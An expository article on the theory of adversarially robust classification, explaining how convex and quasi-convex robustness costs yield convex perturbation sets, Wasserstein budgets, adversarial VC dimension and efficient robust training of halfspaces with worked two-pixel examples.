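# Convex perturbation sets in robust machine learning, and when a convex robustness cost supports uniform convergence

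## Background: perturbation sets, robustness costs and uniform convergence

Adversarially robust machine learning studies models whose inputs an attacker may alter. A classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input, can correctly label nearly every photograph in a test set and still fail when an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. Robust training tries to prevent such failures by seeking a model that is correct on every input the attacker could substitute for the original. Much of the theory assumes that these substitutes form a convex set, roughly a set without dents, gaps or holes, and researchers disagree about how much depends on that assumption.

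Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) write in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* that robustness to tiny adversarial changes is "far from reach" for modern large-scale systems, and that the theory of provable guarantees is even further behind.

### A two-pixel image

An image with two pixels, of brightness 0.6 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, can be written as the point x = (0.6, 0.3) in the plane. Its correct label is "bright", and a classifier labels an image "bright" when the two values add up to at least 0.75. Here they add up to 0.9, so the classifier is right.

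An adversary who can change each pixel by at most 0.1 can reach any image in a square of side 0.2 centred on x. The darkest image in this square, (0.5, 0.2), has a sum of 0.7, and the classifier labels it dark. If the adversary could change each pixel by only 0.05, the sum could not fall below 0.8, and the classifier would be correct on every image in the smaller square.

The square is the perturbation set of x, written U(x), which contains the inputs an adversary may substitute for x. Montasser requires only that U(x) contain at least one point, so whoever models the attack chooses its shape and size. In robust optimization, an older field that plans for the worst case over a range of possible data, the usual name is "uncertainty set". Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call it a neighborhood, N(x).

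A loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how wrong a model h is on an input x whose correct label is y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The robust loss is the largest loss over the perturbation set:

max over z in U(x) of ℓ(h(z), y).

For the two-pixel image and the larger square, the ordinary 0-1 loss is 0 and the robust loss is 1. The average of the robust loss over the whole population of examples is the robust risk. Nobody has the whole population, so training has to work with a sample (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Robust empirical risk minimization chooses, from a class H of candidate models, the h with the smallest average robust loss on that sample:

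(1/n) · Σᵢ max over z in U(xᵢ) of ℓ(h(z), yᵢ).

In practice, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by running known attacks on each training example and penalizing the model when one succeeds. Lange and colleagues point out that this protects only against the kinds of attack the trainer anticipated, so a new attack may still succeed. Statistical theory mostly assumes that the exact maximum can be found.

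### Costs and budgets

One can also start from a price instead of a set. The robustness cost c(z, x) is what the adversary pays to turn x into z, and the budget is the most the adversary may pay. With a budget of ε for each example, the perturbation set is

U(x) = {z : c(z, x) ≤ ε}.

In the two-pixel example the cost is the larger of the two pixel changes and the budget is 0.1.

The robustness cost goes by several names. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) calls it a transportation cost, a term from the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at minimum cost, and typically takes it to be a squared distance. In strategic classification, the "adversary" is a person, such as a loan applicant, who changes their own features to get a better decision. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) calls the cost in this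 setting a manipulation cost and gives the Mahalanobis distance as the usual choice, which makes changes in some directions cost more than in others. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022), a person manipulates their features when doing so gets them the better label and costs no more than that label is worth to them, so the label's value acts as the budget.

The cost formulation contains the set formulation as a special case. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) considers a cost that is 0 for any move of length at most ε and infinite for any longer move. An adversary that maximizes loss minus cost can then move to any point within distance ε at no cost but never moves farther, so training against it is ordinary adversarial training over a ball of radius ε. Both this paper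 and the work of Sinha and colleagues also assign an infinite cost to changing the label, so the adversary can alter only the input.

A budget may also limit the average perturbation across the data. With two images and an average budget of 0.1, the adversary can perturb one image by 0.2 and leave the other unchanged. Such an adversary in effect chooses an altered data distribution from a Wasserstein ball around the original one.

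### Convex sets and functions

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The square around x is convex, and so is a disc. If the adversary may change either pixel by up to 0.1 but not both, the reachable images form a plus sign centred on x, which is not convex. It contains the points (0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) but not their midpoint (0.55, 0.25), because both pixels are altered there.

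The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. In the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the set. The hull of the plus sign is a diamond whose corners are the four tips.

A function f is convex if, for any two points a and b and any θ between 0 and 1,

f(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≤ θf(a) + (1 − θ)f(b),

which means that a chord between two points of the graph never runs below the graph. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the two pixels, the cost δ₁² + δ₂² is convex, and its graph over the plane is a round bowl. The number of altered pixels is a cost that is not convex. Changing either pixel alone costs 1, but the midpoint of two such changes costs 2.

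A halfspace is everything on one side of a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a line. The word also means the linear classifier that labels a point by which side it is on, "yes" if w·x ≥ b and "no" otherwise, where w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x with weights w. The brightness classifier is a halfspace with w = (1, 1) and b = 0.75.

The support function of a set A records how far A extends in each direction w. In symbols, as in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) apart from the choice of letters, it is

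σ_A(w) = max over a in A of w·a.

For halfspaces, the support function gives the robust loss directly. If D is the set of displacements z − x available to the adversary, the lowest score the adversary can produce is w·x − σ_D(−w). The classifier is right on every substitute for a "yes" example exactly when this score is at least b. In the two-pixel example, the square gives σ_D(−w) = 0.2, so the score can drop from 0.9 to 0.7, which is below the threshold. The plus sign and the diamond both give 0.1, so the score stays at 0.8 or above, even though the diamond contains many images that the plus sign does not.

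### From the sample to the population

A small average loss on the training sample matters only if it carries over to new data, which it does for a single model fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the average of n losses between 0 and 1 differs from the population average by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). So 738 examples are enough to estimate the population average to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

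Training, though, picks a model after seeing the sample, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. Uniform convergence rules this out by requiring sample averages to be within ε of population averages for all models in the class at once, with high probability. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove that this holds for a finite class by adding up the failure probabilities of its members. For N models and a failure probability of δ, log(2N/δ)/(2ε²) examples suffice. At the same margin and confidence as before, about 2,100 examples are enough for a thousand models and about 3,500 for a million.

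Uniform convergence justifies empirical minimization by a short argument. Write L for the population average of the loss and L_S for the sample average. Let ĥ be the model with the smallest L_S, and h* the model in the class with the smallest L. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, once for each model, and the middle step holds because ĥ minimizes the sample average. So with a margin of 5 points, the trained model is at most 10 points worse than the best one in the class. The argument works for any loss, including the robust loss, provided the averages of that loss converge uniformly.

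In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) use "uniform convergence" differently, to mean that optimal robust classifiers approach the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error, as the adversary's budget shrinks to zero.

Infinite classes, such as the class of all halfspaces, need a measure of size other than a count. The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a class of yes/no functions is the size of the largest set of points on which the class realizes every pattern of answers. Thresholds on a line, which answer "yes" to the left of some cutoff, have VC dimension 1, because no threshold answers "no" on the left one of two points and "yes" on the right one. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points must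 contain the middle one. Halfspaces have VC dimension 3 in the plane and d + 1 in d dimensions. In ordinary classification with the 0-1 loss, uniform convergence holds if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

### Why the robust losses are the class that matters

Strictly, uniform convergence applies to the losses, since those are the functions being averaged, rather than to the classifiers. With the ordinary 0-1 loss, the classifiers and their losses have the same VC dimension, because once the correct label is known, the loss on an example determines the prediction and vice versa.

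The robust loss breaks this link because it depends on predictions throughout U(x), mostly at points outside the sample. Two classifiers can agree on every training input and still differ in robust loss if only one of them is wrong on a small region of a perturbation set.

Montasser turns such pockets into a proof that the two VC dimensions can lie arbitrarily far apart. The smallest interesting case has two inputs x₁ and x₂, both with the correct label "yes", and two perturbation sets that do not overlap. These can be ordinary round balls. Pick four different points near the inputs, a and c in U(x₁), b and d in U(x₂), and let four classifiers answer "yes" everywhere except as follows:

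| Answers "no" only at | Robust loss at x₁ | Robust loss at x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c and d | 1 | 1 |

The robust losses realize all four patterns on the two examples, so their VC dimension is at least 2. The classifiers themselves have VC dimension 1. No pair of points gets all four patterns, because every classifier gives c and d the same answer, and no classifier answers "no" to both points of any other pair. The same construction with m inputs and 2ᵐ classifiers gives robust losses with VC dimension at least m, while the classifiers' VC dimension stays at most 1.

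The relevant quantity is therefore the VC dimension of the robust 0-1 losses, which Cullina and colleagues named the adversarial VC dimension. They showed that it bounds the number of examples that robust empirical risk minimization needs. It can be larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension, though the two are equal for halfspaces under the usual norm-bounded attacks. When every perturbation set has at most k points, one can replace each example with all its perturbed versions and treat the result as a larger ordinary data set. The VC dimension then grows by a factor of order log k at most. A ball has infinitely many points, so this bound is uninformative for the most commonly used perturbation sets.

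The evidence on uniform convergence for neural networks is mixed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that the classical results do not imply uniform convergence of the robust loss, but points to growing evidence that it holds for deep networks in practice. Montasser cites a 2018 observation by Schmidt and colleagues that robust error can be much higher on test data than on training data, even when ordinary error is barely higher. These findings are compatible because a large gap at one sample size may still close with more data.

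None of these definitions requires U(x) to be convex, and there are four views of what convexity adds. The first is that assuming convexity is harmless for linear classifiers, because a linear classifier has the same worst case over a set as over its convex hull, as with the plus sign and the diamond. The second, which rests on the work of Sinha and colleagues, is that the cost should be convex. If it curves upward steeply enough, the worst-case input becomes easy to find, which helps both training and its guarantees. The third, which Montasser supports, is that robust learning does not need convex sets, only learning algorithms other than robust empirical risk minimization. The fourth is that real perturbation sets are not convex. An attacker can put a sticker on one corner of a sign or on another, but nobody carries out the attack that averages those two images, which would have a half-transparent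 sticker on each corner.

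## How a convex cost produces convex sets

Three of these four views concern the perturbation set, and one concerns the cost. A short theorem shows that if the cost is convex, so is every perturbation set it defines. The converse is false, because some nonconvex costs also produce convex sets. The distinction between convex costs and convex sets doesn't matter for an adversary with a fixed budget per example, but it does for one with an average budget.

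### From a cost to a set

Fix an input x and a budget ε, and suppose that c(z, x) is convex as a function of the substitute z. Take two substitutes a and b that the adversary can afford, so that c(a, x) ≤ ε and c(b, x) ≤ ε. For any θ between 0 and 1,

c(θa + (1 − θ)b, x) ≤ θc(a, x) + (1 − θ)c(b, x) ≤ θε + (1 − θ)ε = ε.

So the adversary can choose any point on the segment from a to b, which means that U(x) = {z : c(z, x) ≤ ε} is convex. A set of points where a function stays at or below some level is called a sublevel set.

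The proof needs less than convexity. It is enough that a point between a and b never costs more than the dearer of the two:

c(θa + (1 − θ)b, x) ≤ max{c(a, x), c(b, x)}.

A function that satisfies this for all a, b and θ is quasi-convex, and the perturbation sets are convex at every budget if and only if the cost is quasi-convex. To see why quasi-convexity is necessary, suppose the sets are all convex, and let the budget be the larger of the costs of any two points a and b. Both points lie in U(x), so the segment between them does too, and every point on it has a cost within the budget. Boyd and Vandenberghe give √|t| as an example of a quasi-convex function in *Convex Optimization*. It is not convex, because its graph flattens as t moves away from zero, but its sublevel sets are all intervals.

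More generally, applying an increasing function to a cost keeps the same family of perturbation sets and changes only the budget that corresponds to each set. Distance, squared distance and the square root of distance all produce round balls. A ball of radius 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 0.1 for distance, 0.01 for squared distance and about 0.32 for the square root of distance. The first two costs are convex and the third is not, but with matching budgets, an adversary with a fixed budget per example can make the same perturbations under all three.

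The theorem holds x fixed, so the shape of the set may change from one example to the next. Sinha and colleagues mention one family of costs that behaves this way, the Bregman divergences

c(z, x) = h(z) − h(x) − ∇h(x)·(z − x),

where h is any differentiable convex function. For fixed x this is a convex function of z minus a linear one, so it is convex. With h(t) = t log t for a single pixel of brightness t, brightening the pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.039, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.006. The same budget buys a larger change to a bright pixel than to a dark one, though the perturbation set is an interval in both cases.

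### From a set to a cost

Sometimes the set comes first. Someone knows which displacements the adversary can make and wants a cost that matches. A cost of 0 inside the set and infinity outside always works, and it is convex whenever the set is, but it does not grade displacements by size. Cullina and colleagues use a construction that does. They start from a set B of displacements that is nonempty, closed, convex and origin-symmetric, meaning that it contains −u whenever it contains u. They then define

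‖u‖_B = inf{t ≥ 0 : u ∈ tB},

where tB is B scaled by the factor t. The number ‖u‖_B is how far B has to grow or shrink to just reach u. If B is the square of side 0.2 centred on the origin, then the displacement (0.05, −0.2) has ‖u‖_B = 2, because the square has to double in size to reach it.

Convexity of B makes this a convex cost. Suppose u lies in sB and v lies in tB, with s and t positive. Then u/s and v/t lie in B, and

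(u + v)/(s + t) = [s/(s + t)]·(u/s) + [t/(s + t)]·(v/t)

is a point on the segment between them, so it lies in B as well. Hence ‖u + v‖_B ≤ s + t. Letting s and t shrink as far as they can gives the triangle inequality, ‖u + v‖_B ≤ ‖u‖_B + ‖v‖_B. Multiplying u by a number also multiplies ‖u‖_B by that number's absolute value, with symmetry covering the negative numbers. A function with these two properties is a seminorm, and together they give

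‖θu + (1 − θ)v‖_B ≤ θ‖u‖_B + (1 − θ)‖v‖_B.

The cost c(z, x) = ‖z − x‖_B is convex in z. Because B is closed, a budget of 1 gives back exactly the set x + B, and a budget of ε gives x + εB.

A seminorm, unlike a norm, can assign zero cost to a nonzero displacement. If the adversary can change the first pixel without limit and the second by at most 0.1, B is an infinite strip, and moving along it has zero cost. If B lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, scaling B never reaches a displacement outside that subspace, so the cost there is infinite. The cost is convex even when B is not symmetric. For example, if an adversary can only darken pixels, by up to 0.1 each, B is a square with the origin at one corner. The same formula gives a convex cost, which is infinite for any displacement that brightens a pixel.

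Costs built from a single set B depend only on the displacement z − x, so all the perturbation sets have the same shape. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) calls such costs instance-invariant. It uses the term instance-wise for costs whose shape may vary with the example, as with the Bregman divergences.

### Three costs at the same budget

Consider the displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their midpoint (½, ½) under three costs:

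| Cost of the displacement (a, b) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | Affordable displacements at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm, \|a\| + \|b\| | 1 | 1 | 1 | a diamond |
| number of changed coordinates | 1 | 1 | 2 | a cross made of the two axes |
| (√\|a\| + √\|b\|)² | 1 | 1 | 2 | a four-pointed star with sides that curve inward |

Both displacements are within a budget of 1 under every cost, but their midpoint is within it only under the ℓ1 norm. The cross and the star are therefore not convex.

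With two coordinates, a cost that counts changed coordinates allows every displacement once the budget reaches 2, so the perturbation set is the whole plane, which is convex. A cost that is not quasi-convex can therefore give a convex set at particular budgets. The third cost gives a non-convex set at every positive budget, because doubling a displacement doubles its cost, so a larger budget produces a larger star of the same shape.

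The first and third costs are ℓp costs, (|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1 and p = ½. Under any ℓp cost, the two displacements each have cost 1 and their midpoint has cost 2^(1/p − 1). The midpoint's cost is 0.71 for p = 2, the Euclidean distance, and it exceeds 1 exactly when p < 1. The construction of Cullina and colleagues therefore covers the ℓp balls for p ≥ 1 but not for p < 1.

The star also shows that a sum of quasi-convex costs need not be quasi-convex. The costs √|a| and √|b| are each quasi-convex, but the sublevel sets of their sum are stars, and squaring the sum does not change their shape. Sums of convex costs are always convex. The larger of two quasi-convex costs is also always quasi-convex. For example, the sublevel sets of the larger of √|a| and √|b| are squares.

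### Operations that keep a set convex

An attack may have several limits or steps, and Boyd and Vandenberghe list operations that preserve convexity, including intersection. If an adversary may change each pixel in a two-pixel image by at most 0.1 and both pixels together by at most 0.15, the perturbation set is the intersection of a square and a diamond. Both shapes are convex, so a segment with both ends in the intersection lies in each shape, and therefore in the intersection. By the same argument, a convex perturbation set stays convex when it is restricted to valid images, whose brightness values all lie between 0 and 1.

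Linear maps, with or without a constant shift, also preserve convexity, because they send segments to segments. Blurring an image is a linear map, so blurring every image in a convex perturbation set gives another convex set. The set of all inputs that such a map sends into a convex set is also convex. For example, suppose the adversary may alter an image in any way that keeps its blurred version inside a given square. The allowed images form a convex set, because blurring the segment between any two of them gives a segment inside the square.

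If the adversary makes one displacement from a set A and then another from a set B, the total displacement lies in the sum A + B = {u + v : u in A, v in B}. Addition is a linear map, and A + B is the image of A × B under it, so A + B is convex when A and B are.

A union of convex perturbation sets, however, need not be convex. The plus sign from the two-pixel example is a union of two convex segments, and an adversary who can choose between two kinds of attack likewise has the union of their perturbation sets. A union corresponds to the pointwise minimum of the two costs, and the minimum of two convex functions need not even be quasi-convex.

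Non-linear feature maps also usually destroy convexity. For example, the map t ↦ (t, t²) turns the interval [−1, 1] into an arc of a parabola that contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1). A set that is convex in the pixels may therefore not be convex in the features a model computes from them.

There are exceptions, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of optimization over uncertain probability distributions, describes one as surprising. In one dimension, it concerns all pairs of a mean μ and a variance σ² that are close to a reference pair, in the sense that (μ − m)² + (σ − s)² ≤ r². Replace the variance by the second moment M = σ² + μ², which is a quadratic change of variables. The set stays convex, and multiplying out the squares shows why. The condition becomes

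M − 2mμ − 2s√(M − μ²) ≤ r² − m² − s².

Since M − μ² is concave, its square root is concave too. The minus sign in front makes that term convex, and the other terms on the left are linear. The set is therefore a sublevel set of a convex function, and so is convex.

### Sets of distributions

For an adversary with an average budget, let P₀ be the original data distribution and P the altered one. A coupling of the two is a joint distribution M of a pair (Z, Z₀) in which Z on its own has distribution P and Z₀ on its own has distribution P₀. The survey pictures the distributions as two piles of sand and the coupling as a plan for moving sand from the second pile to form the first. The Wasserstein cost is the average cost of the cheapest plan,

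W_c(P, P₀) = inf over couplings M of E_M[c(Z, Z₀)],

and the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P₀ contains every P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. In this literature the ball is also known as an optimal transport ambiguity set.

The ball is convex whatever the cost. Let P₁ and P₂ belong to it, and let η be any small positive number. By the definition of the infimum there are couplings M₁ and M₂, of P₁ and P₂ with P₀, whose average costs are at most ρ + η. Mix them with weights θ and 1 − θ:

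M = θM₁ + (1 − θ)M₂.

Under M, Z has distribution θP₁ + (1 − θ)P₂, and Z₀ has distribution θP₀ + (1 − θ)P₀ = P₀. So M is a coupling of the mixture with P₀. Its average cost is the same weighted average of the two original costs, which is at most ρ + η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, W_c(θP₁ + (1 − θ)P₂, P₀) ≤ ρ, and the mixture belongs to the ball. The proof uses only the average of c, so it does not require c to be convex.

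The survey uses a different argument, based on duality, to prove the stronger fact that W_c is jointly convex in P and P₀. In the dual problem, a haulier buys sand at the old locations and sells it at the new ones, and the price difference between any two locations cannot exceed the cost of moving sand between them. A duality theorem shows that the haulier's largest possible profit equals W_c(P, P₀). At fixed prices the profit is linear in the pair (P, P₀), so W_c is a supremum of linear functions and therefore convex.

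The ball of distributions can be convex even when the perturbation sets are not. *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) points out that if moving x₀ to x₁ costs at most ε, then the distribution concentrated at x₁ lies in the ball of radius ε around the distribution concentrated at x₀. The converse is also true, since there is only one way to move all the mass from one point to another. Now let the cost be the number of changed coordinates, with a budget of 1. The ball around the distribution concentrated at x contains the distributions concentrated at x + (1, 0) and at x + (0, 1), as well as their equal mixture. It does not contain the distribution concentrated at x + (½, ½), which costs 2 because both coordinates change.

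The mixture corresponds to an adversary who tosses a coin to decide which coordinate to change, whereas the midpoint changes both coordinates by half as much. With the traffic signs, mixing means half of the signs have a sticker on one corner and half have it on another. So the convexity of a Wasserstein ball is no evidence that the underlying perturbation sets are convex.

### Replacing a random perturbation by its mean

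What a convex cost adds is that averaging the substitutes themselves never raises the bill. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that f(E[Z]) ≤ E[f(Z)] for any convex function f and random Z. Take any coupling, and let m(x) be the mean of the substitutes it assigns to x, that is, m(x) = E[Z | Z₀ = x]. If c is convex in its first argument, then

c(m(x), x) ≤ E[c(Z, x) | Z₀ = x].

Averaging both sides over x shows that a plan that always replaces x by m(x) costs no more than the original random plan.

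The coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an average cost of 1 under each of the three costs in the table. Its mean, (½, ½), has a cost of 1 under the ℓ1 norm but 2 under the other two. Under squared Euclidean distance, which is strictly convex, the average cost is still 1 but the mean has a cost of only ½. Quasi-convexity does not guarantee that the cost of the mean is at most the average cost. For example, √|t| is quasi-convex, but if a coin decides between moving a number by 0 and by 1, the average cost is 0.5, while the mean move of 0.5 has a cost of about 0.71.

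The mean must also be a permitted input. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) defines transportation costs to be convex in the first argument and takes its data points from a closed convex set. Images with brightness values anywhere between 0 and 1 form such a set, but text does not, because there is no sentence halfway between two others.

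Jensen's inequality bounds the cost of the mean perturbation but not the loss it causes. If the loss is concave in the input, the mean perturbation causes at least as much loss as the random one does on average, so the adversary gains nothing by randomizing. With other losses, the adversary may gain a lot. In the two-pixel example, the brightness sum is 0.15 above the threshold, so darkening both pixels by slightly more than 0.075 changes the label. An adversary who does this two-thirds of the time, and otherwise leaves the image alone, fools the classifier two-thirds of the time. The mean perturbation darkens each pixel by only about 0.05, which is too little to change the label.

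### A budget per example and a budget on average

If the cost is the larger of the two pixel changes, that random plan costs about 0.05 on average. An adversary limited to a cost of 0.05 on every example can never fool the classifier on this image, but one limited to 0.05 on average can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to two-thirds by making smaller changes on some occasions and larger ones on others.

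How much this helps depends on how steeply the cost rises. A common choice is to average the p-th power of the distance and take the p-th root. Limiting this quantity to 0.05 lets the adversary fool the classifier at a rate of up to (0.05/0.075)ᵖ, which is 67 percent for p = 1, 44 percent for p = 2 and under 2 percent for p = 10. As p grows, the average budget approaches a budget per example. The limit is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains depends only on the longest move, however little probability mass moves that far.

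The other extreme is a cost of 0 for leaving an input alone and 1 for any change. This cost is quasi-convex but not convex. A budget of 0.05 per example allows no change, but an average budget of 0.05 lets the adversary replace 5 percent of the data with anything. With this cost, W_c is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

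The distributions an adversary can reach with a budget per example also form a convex set. Each has a coupling with the original distribution in which every move stays within the budget, and mixing two such couplings preserves this property. According to the survey, the ∞-Wasserstein distance needs more careful treatment because the longest move is only a quasi-convex function of the transport plan, while the average cost is linear.

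With a budget per example, the adversary's power depends only on the perturbation sets, so replacing a convex cost with a quasi-convex one that has the same sets does not change it. With an average budget, the cost of each move matters too. Distance and squared distance have the same round balls, but averaging distance gave the error rate of 67 percent, while averaging squared distance gave 44 percent. The cost of each move also matters when a model's trainer penalizes perturbation instead of setting a budget, as Sinha and colleagues do in their robust surrogate, which is the largest value of the loss minus a penalty weight times the cost.

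## The view that convexity costs nothing, because a set can be replaced by its convex hull

Suppose a factory must keep its use of steel within its stock, without knowing exactly how much steel each product will need. If a production plan stays within the stock under two possible lists of requirements, it also does so under any weighted average of the two, because the steel used is the same weighted average of two permissible amounts. Adding all such averages to the uncertainty set therefore rules out no plan. For this reason, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, list convexity among four assumptions that can be made for linear problems without loss of generality. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) gives the same rule for the closed convex hull, which also includes the hull's boundary.

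Gorissen and colleagues extend the other three assumptions to nonlinear problems, but not the assumption of convexity. Halfspaces are linear in this sense, but most neural networks are not.

### The same worst case for every halfspace

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, apply the argument to classifiers. Write y = 1 for the label "yes" and y = −1 for "no", so that a halfspace is right at z when y(w·z − b) is positive. Suppose it is right on all of U(x). Any point z in the convex hull is an average θ₁z₁ + … + θₖzₖ of points in U(x), where the weights θᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Then

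y(w·z − b) = θ₁y(w·z₁ − b) + … + θₖy(w·zₖ − b) > 0,

so the halfspace is right at z too. In the other direction, the hull contains U(x), so any mistake in U(x) is also a mistake in the hull. Every halfspace therefore has the same robust 0-1 loss on U(x) as on its hull. A linear classifier that is right about a sign with a sticker on either corner is also right about the average of the two images, with its half-transparent stickers.

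Taking the closed hull can add points where a classifier is wrong, even if it is right on all of U(x). For example, if the correct label is "yes", a classifier that outputs "yes" only for t > 0 is right on the set 0 < t ≤ 1 but wrong at 0, which the closed hull contains. This cannot happen if U(x) is closed and bounded.

The quantity y(w·x − b) is the margin of the example. As in the two-pixel example, the support function gives the lowest margin that an adversary with displacements D can produce:

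y(w·x − b) − σ_D(−yw).

For a box that lets each coordinate move by up to ε, the adversary moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total drop of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

For example, let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0, and let x = (1, 0.4, 0.6) have the label "yes". The margin is 2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.9. With ε = 0.5, the worst input in the box is (0.5, 0.9, 0.1), where the margin is 1 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.15. This agrees with the formula, since ‖w‖₁ = 3.5 and 1.9 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 0.15. The classifier is correct throughout the box, and would be for any ε below 1.9/3.5, about 0.54. The worst input is a corner of the box, so an adversary restricted to the eight corners can lower the margin as much as one who can choose any point in the box.

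For other norms, the margin falls by ε‖w‖_*, where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w·u over all u of norm at most 1. Learning a robust halfspace therefore means finding one with a large margin relative to ‖w‖_*. Montasser and colleagues use this to handle random label noise. If some halfspace is robust at radius ε before noise flips each label with probability η < 1/2, then for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, their method finds, in polynomial time, a halfspace whose robust error at radius ε/2 is at most η plus a chosen tolerance.

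### Training with a separation oracle

Even if a set and its convex hull give the same loss, the worst input may still be hard to find. For noiseless data, Montasser and colleagues give a training algorithm that needs only a separation oracle for each perturbation set U(x). Given a point z, the oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a direction v such that v·z′ ≤ v·z for every z′ in U(x). For a box, the oracle compares each coordinate of z with its limits. In three dimensions, if the third coordinate is too large, it returns v = (0, 0, 1).

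The algorithm assumes that some halfspace is right on every perturbation of every training example. With b = 0 for simplicity, it has three parts:

1. **The ellipsoid method.** This finds a point in a convex set K, given a separation oracle for K. It starts with an ellipsoid big enough to contain K and asks the oracle about the centre. If the centre is not in K, the oracle's direction shows which half of the ellipsoid can be discarded. The method draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half and repeats. The volume shrinks by a guaranteed factor each time, so the method soon finds a point or establishes that K is empty.
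2. **The robustness check.** Given weights w and an example (x, y), the inputs that w labels wrongly form the halfspace y(w·z) ≤ 0. Its overlap with a convex U(x) is convex, so the ellipsoid method can search it. The oracle for U(x) tests whether a point is in U(x), and computing w·z tests whether w labels it wrongly. The search returns either a perturbation that fools w or the answer that there is none.
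3. **The search over weights.** The weights that are right on every perturbation of every example form a convex set, since an average of two such vectors also gives a positive margin everywhere. The ellipsoid method proposes a w, and the robustness check tries it on each example. If the check finds a z with y(w·z) ≤ 0, then all the weights being sought satisfy y(w′·z) > 0, which tells the method which half to discard.

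The running time is polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution. For the closed, convex and symmetric sets that Cullina and colleagues studied, a halfspace found this way also does well on new data, given enough examples.

If U(x) is not convex, the algorithm needs an oracle for its convex hull, and a fast one may not exist. Suppose the input has one coordinate for each pair of cities. The adversary divides the cities into two groups, which sets a coordinate to 1 if its two cities are in different groups and to 0 otherwise. Finding a halfspace's lowest score over these inputs is then the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The hull is a polytope, but no efficient procedure can find its worst point for every halfspace unless P = NP.

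Montasser and colleagues also prove a converse, which implies that no other algorithm can avoid this difficulty. They show that an efficient procedure just to compute the robust loss of any halfspace on a convex U(x) yields an efficient approximate separation oracle for U(x). To locate a point z relative to U(x), one can search for a halfspace that contains all of U(x) but not z. Computing the robust loss shows whether a candidate contains U(x), and a known result converts such yes-or-no answers into approximate separating directions, which the ellipsoid method can use to search the candidates. The search either finds a halfspace that separates z from U(x) or establishes that z is within a chosen distance γ of U(x).

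### Hulls in feature space

The argument also covers some curved decision boundaries. Suppose a classifier labels x positive when w·φ(x) > 0, where φ is a feature map. The image φ(U(x)) of the perturbation set is often not convex, but the classifier is linear in the features, so an oracle for the convex hull of the image is enough.

The map φ(t) = (t, t²) sends the interval [−1, 1] to an arc of a parabola. The arc's convex hull is the set of points (a, s) with a² ≤ s ≤ 1, and its oracle is simple. A point with s > 1 lies beyond the hull in the direction (0, 1), and a point with s < a² lies beyond it in the direction (2a, −1), which is perpendicular to the parabola's tangent at t = a.

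Working with the convex hull can become computationally intractable in higher dimensions. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result that, assuming NP ≠ RP, minimizing the robust empirical risk of quadratic classifiers against a box is intractable, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. A quadratic classifier becomes a halfspace when each point is mapped to the products of pairs of its coordinates. With an efficient oracle for the convex hull of a box's image under this map, their algorithm would solve the problem efficiently, so no such oracle can exist under the same assumption.

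### Turning the worst case into a minimum

For perturbation sets with a convenient description, there is a more practical method than the ellipsoid algorithm. The usual classification losses decrease as the margin m grows. Examples are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst loss is therefore the loss at the worst margin. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this to write the robust logistic loss for a box of half-width c as

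log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + c‖w‖₁)).

When the support function has no closed-form formula, training requires minimizing over the weights a maximum over perturbations. Duality turns the inner maximum into a minimum over dual variables, so training becomes a single minimization over the weights and dual variables together.

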